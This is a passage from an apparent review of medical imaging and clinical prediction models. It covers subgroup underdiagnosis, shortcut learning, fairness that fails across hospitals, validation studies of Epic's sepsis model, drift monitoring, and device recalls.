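In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 fared worst instead, but the figure for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images.

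A shortage of images can explain only part of this. About 2% of the Boston images came from patients under 20, and about 6% of the images with a recorded race came from Hispanic patients, but 48% came from women. The results were also not consistently worse in the smallest combined groups.

Inaccurate labels are another possible explanation. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), a reply to the study, points out that software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. When checked against radiologists, the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 (F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, and 1 is perfect). The reply argues that these data can't be used to tell a biased model from a biased dataset, but it doesn't claim that the models are fair.

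Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued against random noise as the explanation because noise would increase both missed disease and false alarms, whereas the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. This is a good argument against noise, but a model that has learned that young patients are rarely ill would produce the same pattern.

Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

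### A label that measured spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm was not a deep learning model, but a neural network trained to predict cost would probably have had the same problem.

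This algorithm could have passed an ordinary validation study at every hospital, because the study would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

Chest X-ray labels may have a milder version of the same defect. They come from clinical reports, so if doctors miss disease more often in one group, some ill patients in that group are labeled healthy. A model tested against those labels is then scored as correct when it repeats the doctors' mistakes.

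### Subtypes hidden inside a label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases the network had missed and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces among them had no chest tube, a sign of treatment that a model can use as a shortcut to detect the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether a tube was present for every pneumothorax in the test set.

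The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a chest tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflects the patients with tubes, who had already been treated and made up 80% of the cases. A hospital would want the model to find the untreated patients, because they are in far more danger.

A model can also perform worse on some subtypes without relying on a shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (81 of the 643 cases) and 90.0% of subtle ones (38 cases). Rarity alone doesn't explain the lower rates, because the model detected 95.7% of an even rarer type (29 cases).

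Researchers can look for hidden subtypes in three ways. They can list the subtypes in advance and label them, which finds only the subtypes they thought of. They can have an expert study the errors, as happened with the chest tubes. Or they can use software to group similar cases and then compare the groups' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the group with many errors had a tube, against 84% of the group with few errors. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method found nothing useful. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why grouping can fail. Grouping relies on the network's internal representation, and a network learns in training to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, which may include the variation that causes errors.

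A hospital that compared performance only by age, sex and race would have missed the problem with chest tubes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that important failures often occur in groups of patients that developers can't identify from the information they have on file.

### Recognising race from an image

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans, although radiologists have generally believed that scans don't reveal it. On outside data, the networks predicted self-reported race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 from chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms.

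The researchers largely failed to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference to the networks' performance. The networks could usually predict race from a ninth of the image, and they still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

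*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasounds accurately across institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and not reliably at a second institution. The experiments suggest that these networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

Gichoya and colleagues consider the ability to recognize a patient's race from images an enormous risk for every imaging model, because a model could use race to make its predictions without the doctors checking the images noticing. Whether models actually do this is disputed. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a network may encode race in its internal representation without using it to predict disease.

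### Models corrected at one site

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether encoding demographic attributes is associated with unfair predictions. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four findings (no disease, enlarged heart, pleural effusion and pneumothorax), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. They measured encoding by freezing each network and training a simple classifier to predict the attribute from its internal representation. They measured fairness by comparing how often the network missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80.

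Networks for all four findings had performance gaps between groups of patients, as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded an attribute such as age or sex more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect pneumothorax.

Reducing the gaps between patient groups worked well on data from the same hospital. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. Two training methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. GroupDRO trains the network to do better on the group with the worst results, and DANN removes information about the group from the network's representation. However, networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration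 between groups.

The team then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but networks that were fair in Boston were less consistently fair elsewhere. For pleural effusion and age, the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and weakly positive in 3 others.

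Some simple accounting explains how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

Reducing a model's performance gap between patient groups at the site where it was trained does not reduce the gap at other sites. One network trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women in how often it called ill patients healthy. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

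A developer usually can't see future buyers' data, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a network using only the developer's own data. Choosing the network that encoded the least about a patient attribute led, on average, to smaller gaps between groups in outside datasets than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the developer's data. DANN did best among the training methods. These rules of thumb are useful, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, come from 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 test settings, and only one of the outside datasets recorded race.

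### Encoding an attribute and using it

A correlation across networks doesn't prove that encoding causes the gaps. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does by varying how much networks learned about a patient's age while learning to detect disease, and checking whether fairness changed too.

For pleural effusion in the NIH data, networks that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair, with a correlation of 0.22. When the researchers removed selected patients so that those with effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant. The amount of encoding predicted fairness poorly across these datasets. Among networks that encoded age about equally strongly, performance differed by 47%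 per decade of age after training on the biased data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

Brown and colleagues also found that networks detecting enlarged hearts in the Stanford data used race as a shortcut. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. A skin model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients and encoded age strongly, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on the gap, so the researchers concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. That conclusion is shaky, because the correlation between the encoding and the gap was 0.18 (p = 0.07), only slightly weaker than the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

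In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much six foundation models encode patient characteristics and how much they use them, on 230,697 Boston X-rays. To measure use, they removed from each model's representation the information that a linear formula could use to predict a characteristic, retrained the final classifier, and recorded how much its AUROC for ten findings fell.

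| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly but hardly used it. Removing race also barely improved fairness, as the average gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups fell from 0.071 to 0.070.

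The method detects only linear use of race. After the removal, a more flexible network could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91. Part of the gap between racial groups is probably noise, because the best and worst of four imprecise estimates will differ even if the true values are the same. Averaged over all the findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

Kim and colleagues froze the networks and compared AUROCs, while Yang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that finding race in a network's representation is a good reason to test for a shortcut, but isn't by itself evidence of harm.

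### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Some gaps in error rates would remain even without shortcuts or bad labels, because diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, a model detects 80% of the sick, and half of its alerts are correct (a PPV of 50%). It must then falsely flag about 9% of the healthy people in group A and 20% of those in group B.

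| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 100 | 200 |
| Sick and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate (healthy people flagged) | 8.9% | 20% |

Healthy people in group B are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. In general:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

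If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never gives a false alarm or never detects anyone. Suppose a better model lowered group B's false-positive rate to 8.9% and still detected 80% of the sick. Its PPV in group B would then be 69%, so an alert would mean a 50% risk for a patient in group A and a 69% risk for a patient in group B.

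Calibrated probabilities lead to the same conflict. If a model is calibrated within a group, its average stated probability there equals the prevalence. Let a be the average probability it gives to sick people and b the average it gives to healthy people. Then:

prevalence = prevalence × a + (1 − prevalence) × b

This rearranges to prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = b ÷ (1 − a). Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same prevalence, except when prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). If prevalence differs, an imperfect model that is calibrated in each group has to give different average scores to the sick, the healthy or both. This is consistent with the trade-off between error rates and calibration that Yang and colleagues observed.

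A difference in prevalence justifies only a gap in error rates of about the size it predicts. If group B's false-positive rate were 30%, with sensitivity still at 80%, its PPV would be 40%, and prevalence would not explain why its alerts were less often correct. A difference in prevalence also does not justify a low AUROC for untreated pneumothorax or poor calibration in one group. This reasoning assumes that the difference in prevalence is real. If doctors underdiagnose a group, the labels make that group look healthier than it is.

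A gap between subgroups can matter even when prevalence fully explains it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' models wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often when the patients were young. A "healthy" result was still more likely to be right for a young patient than for an older one, because fewer young patients were ill. The researchers nevertheless consider the higher rate of missed disease unfair, since an ill young person doesn't benefit from others of the same age being healthy. Whether to equalise the rate of missed disease or the reliability of a "healthy" result depends on which error does more harm in the particular use.

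### How few patients a subgroup contains

Checking for these gaps takes more patients than most subgroups contain. If a model detects 18 of the 20 sick patients in a subgroup, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from roughly 70% to 97%. The model could therefore be missing anywhere from about 3% to 30% of the sick patients in this group.

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 200 sick patients from each group. If the disease affects 2% of people and the smaller group makes up 6% of patients, the study would have to follow nearly 170,000 patients to find 200 sick patients in that group.

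Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' categories of sex, age, race and insurance would give 180 combinations, but they combined only two attributes at a time and left out any group with 15 or fewer members. Testing many groups also produces false positives, since about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. And finding no significant difference in a small subgroup is weak evidence of fairness, as in the Toronto silent trial, where girls had only six affected kidneys.

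### Remedies away from the training hospital

Any remedy should be tested on patients from places other than where it was developed, because Yang and colleagues' corrections often failed to carry over. By that standard, removing information about the patient's group has the best support, though only on average. It can also be harmful when the attribute matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer. Some fairness corrections narrow the gap between groups partly by making predictions worse for everyone.

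More data alone did not solve the problem of scarcity. The model that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained on all three collections still underdiagnosed women and young patients more often. Collecting the cases that a model gets wrong, such as untreated pneumothorax, seems more promising, but these studies did not test this approach at another hospital.

**Image augmentation** means training on altered copies of the images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays so that networks would learn less about who the patient was. This reduced disparities in error rates by 22% between the sexes, 14% between age groups and 5% between racial groups, so nearly all of the racial disparity remained. One advantage of the method is that it doesn't require data on patients' race or sex. Wang and colleagues used the Stanford X-rays for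 external validation, but results from one outside hospital can't show that a correction works in general.

The most striking figures come from training on synthetic images. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated about 84,000 artificial X-rays with a balanced mix of diseases. As the synthetic share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the gap in one network's AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010. However, the real test images came from the same public collections as the training data. It is also unclear whether the fairness results were measured on real patients, because the network's AUROC in the demographic comparison averaged about 0.90, which is close to its score on synthetic images but above its scores of 0.82 to 0.86 on the three real collections.

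Separate thresholds for each group can easily equalise the rate of missed disease, but they may create large differences in false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that equalising both error rates sometimes requires making the predictions for one group worse. The hospital must also know which group each patient belongs to, and people do not always report their race consistently. A threshold set at one hospital may also not work at another. Lee and colleagues' 72-hour kidney model flagged nearly every patient in Boston when it used the threshold from Goyang. A hospital would therefore have to set each group's threshold on its own patients, and a small group may include only 20 sick patients.

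## Systems observed in everyday use

Most of the studies described so far ran models on stored records, where the output could not affect anyone's care. Once a hospital starts using a model, researchers can see how often it alerts and whether the alerts come early enough to be useful. Staff also act on the output, which can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge the model.

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. Version 1 of the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as laboratory results and medication data, and version 2 is a decision-tree model. Neither is a neural network, so the case shows how a prediction model can fail in use but provides little evidence about neural networks in particular.

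### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and Epic suggested alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately. Some may have had a financial reason to do so, because Epic gave incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to a STAT News investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

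*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the model missed another 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

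Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising cases that doctors have already recognised. Singh called Epic's analysis imprecise about what hospitals care about, but did not call it wrong.

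In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model's results depend on which of its scores are counted. They changed only that choice, using data from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
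| Only those that also came before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test counted as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' existing suspicions.

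The AUROC of 0.47 probably understates the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which generally gave patients without sepsis more chances to reach a high score, because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas patients with sepsis met the definition a median of 5 hours after arrival. Early scores are also based on fewer test results.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. The studies gave 11 separate results, from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The pooled figure is less precise than it looks, because two of the three studies used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so the pooled analysis must have counted some patients twice.

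In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6% in two Houston emergency departments when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert. Over the whole hospital stay the PPV was 31.4%, but that figure counts late alerts as correct. In half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis.

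An Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published benefits for patients. Some evidence supports this. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, a team that used Epic's warning system in an emergency department describes a randomised comparison of about 600 patients, in which notifying pharmacists shortened the wait for antibiotics. An alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, so a poor AUROC does not rule out a benefit. But the benefit may have come more from the pharmacists than from the model.

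### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets hospitals tune it on their own records. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had each tuned it beforehand. They chose a threshold for each system that would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

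| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Sepsis that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 60% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. But even with version 2, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

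The difference in thresholds is a strong reason to validate the model locally. A threshold of 14 in Michigan detected the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. The model also did better at the two health systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, and specialist hospitals see more of it.

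The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour in such cases. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model detected at the chosen threshold from 60% to about 42%. The study also did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

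### Counting patients or counting predictions

A model that runs every 15 minutes scores each patient almost a hundred times a day, so researchers have to decide what counts as one test of it. Per-patient evaluation uses one score from each hospital stay, usually the highest before sepsis began or, for a patient who never had sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. In per-prediction evaluation, researchers check whether sepsis followed each score within a fixed time.

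If a patient's score stays above the threshold for two days before sepsis begins, that counts as one correct alert when PPV is calculated per patient. When it is calculated per prediction, and a high score is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours, the last 16 of the patient's 192 high scores are correct and the other 176 are false alarms, which gives a PPV of 8%. In the four-system study, PPV was 13% to 26% per patient but 2% to 4% per prediction with the four-hour limit.

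Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, where Version 2 was running silently without local tuning.

| Measure | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
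| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient AUROC is biased upwards. For patients with sepsis they had to use the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a period that nobody can identify until afterwards, and false alarms earlier in those patients' stays did not count. Patients without sepsis left after a median of 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. (In Kamran's study the length of stay probably had the opposite effect, because patients without sepsis stayed for days.)

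Tuttle and colleagues calculated the per-prediction AUROC of 0.62 by comparing patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours and then averaging the results. The model produces most of its high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, but that overlap doesn't raise an AUROC calculated this way. The four-system study found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 at three systems and 0.75 at Michigan, using a 12-hour limit and a tuned model.

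The right method depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. Per-patient figures describe the work involved when the first alert puts a patient on a watch list and later ones do nothing, while per-prediction figures are closer when every high score interrupts a nurse. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours as a compromise, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to early false alarms, which can silence later alerts that would have been useful.

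### Deep learning in clinics and screening centres

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs before clinics in Thailand began using it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 of these clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020).

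The system rejects photographs it cannot grade reliably, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 (21%). Many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly, so the photographs were poorer than those in the earlier tests. Patients whose photographs were rejected were sent to a specialist, which could mean a day's travel for someone with healthy eyes. The software also ran on a remote server, so slow internet connections lengthened the queues.

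Patients in these clinics bore the burden when the system withheld an uncertain answer, which researchers overlook if they count only the errors prevented. Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 90% on the photographs it accepts, and refusals have nothing to do with disease. Counting the patients whose photographs it refuses, it would correctly identify about 71% of those with the disease, and the clinic would have to find the rest in some other way. An accuracy study that discards unreadable images would report only the 90%. Beede and colleagues could explain from observation and interviews why the system was hard to use, but they could not determine how many cases it missed or whether it saved anyone's sight.

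*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening in Germany that was large enough to measure results. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme. At 12 sites, each radiologist could choose for each woman whether to read the images with an AI system. The system marked images it classified as normal, and it warned radiologists who were about to judge an image normal if it had classified that image as highly suspicious.

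Of 463,094 women, 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the system. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). When using AI, they called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), so the higher detection rate did not come from calling back more women.

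The main weakness of the evidence is that radiologists chose when to use the system. If they used it more often for women who were more likely to have cancer, the detection rate with AI would be higher even if the system had no effect. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read the images and for the AI's own assessment of them, but could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Detection also measures the screening process rather than women's health, and some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill. MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoids the selection problem by assigning women at random.

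### Drift and how hospitals look for it

A study like PRAIM describes a system over a particular period, and performance can change afterwards. This drift can come from new equipment, new treatment guidelines, different patients or changes in record-keeping, and it is sometimes sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. In the three weeks after each health system's first case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

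The researchers did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more alerts may have been appropriate.

Slower drift is easier to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the study estimated one more missed case and seven more false alarms than in the original period. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that false alarms from three models rose over the years at one hospital while AUROC and the frequency of the conditions stayed about the same. Tracking AUROC alone would not have revealed this increase. Alert rates at a second hospital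 did not rise.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews methods for detecting when medical AI systems degrade. The easiest method compares recent inputs with older ones, using measures such as the average age of patients or the brightness of scans. A second compares recent outputs with older ones, such as how often the model alerts or how confident it is. These two methods work without confirmed diagnoses, so they can't show whether accuracy has fallen. A third compares recent predictions with confirmed diagnoses and raises an alarm when performance falls more than a fixed amount below its original level.

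Checking a model's output against diagnoses is the most informative method, but it is slow even when diagnoses are available. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a hospital sees 40 cases of the disease a month. The sensitivity measured in a single month will usually fall between about 68% and 92% by chance alone, so a real drop to 70% would look like an ordinary bad month. The drop would be fairly clear after six months, but by then the model would have missed about 24 additional patients. Statisticians can shorten the delay with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking after each new patient or at set intervals.

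Hospitals often have to wait to learn whether a model was right. Checking a prediction of whether cancer will return within five years can take up to five years. A woman whose cancer radiologists missed at breast screening may not find out until she has symptoms or is screened again two years later. Patients whom a model classifies as healthy may never have the test that would reveal the mistake. False alarms therefore tend to be discovered sooner than missed cases, and a hospital that looks only at the results confirmed so far can misjudge the model's accuracy.

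Some labels also mark a point later than clinicians would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the criteria for Sepsis-3, a standard definition of the disease. A validation study would count an alert two hours before that point as an early warning, even though it would come five hours after these clinicians, on average, would have started treatment.

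Large language models add another source of drift, because their developers can change them even when the hospital changes nothing. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. Some of these differences may be random, since such models can answer the same question differently on the same day.

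The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included plans for surveillance after deployment.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A useful model prompts treatment, and successful treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted, so the model appears to have been wrong. For example, suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would fall ill. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 cases.

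| Measure | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |

The model has not changed, and it has helped prevent half of the illness. A monitoring team that looked only at positive predictive value and sensitivity might switch it off. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the model could learn that patients like the 30 are safe.

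Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare several ways round this. A hospital can withhold the output for a random sample of patients, which gives an accurate answer but may deny them good care once staff depend on the model. It can watch patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, but health also depends on the season, other treatments and whether staff trust the alerts. Their own method corrects the observed figures with an estimate of how much illness the model has prevented:

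corrected PPV = observed PPV + (illness prevented, as a share of all patients ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, treatment prevented illness in 3% of all patients and the model flagged 10%, so the corrected PPV is 20% + 30%, or 50%. The hospital has to estimate the 3% from its records, and the estimate is right only if the records contain everything that influenced both who got treated and who fell ill, which no test can confirm. The method worked in simulations, but it handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

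A sepsis alert can also make a model look better than it is. The four-system study of Epic's version 2 counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened. If a patient's organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and an alert leads the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, the patient would be counted as a case of sepsis that the model predicted.

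Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy, but note that sepsis rates did not rise after the switch and that all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts. Their comparison of the two versions is still slightly unequal, because staff were receiving version 2's alerts while version 1 ran silently. Tuttle's data avoid this problem because the alerts were silent, and the per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was within the range of the four systems, so the effect seems unlikely to have been large.

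### Recalls and injury reports

Hospitals and manufacturers also report failures to regulators. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean anything from a software update to removing a product from use.

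The share of AI devices recalled, 60 of 950 or about 6%, is not a reliable measure of how often such devices fail. Some had been on sale for many years and others for a few months, and faults have more chances to appear in a widely used product. A company that looks hard for problems may also issue more recalls than one that doesn't. The fault may have nothing to do with the AI, which is often one component of a scanner or monitor. The number of recalls also doesn't show how many patients each fault affected.

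In February 2026, a Reuters investigation raised the possibility that AI had contributed to injuries in sinus operations involving TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. The manufacturer added AI to the system in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten patients were injured. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

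The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish an injury rate. Calculating one requires the number of operations and the share of injuries that people reported, and the reports contain neither. If surgeons used the system in 10,000 operations and reported one injury in ten, ten reports would imply 100 injuries, or 1 in 100 operations. If they used it in 200,000 operations and reported every injury, ten reports would imply a rate of 1 in 20,000. The number of reports may also have risen because surgeons used the system more after 2021, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt reports that nobody would otherwise have filed.

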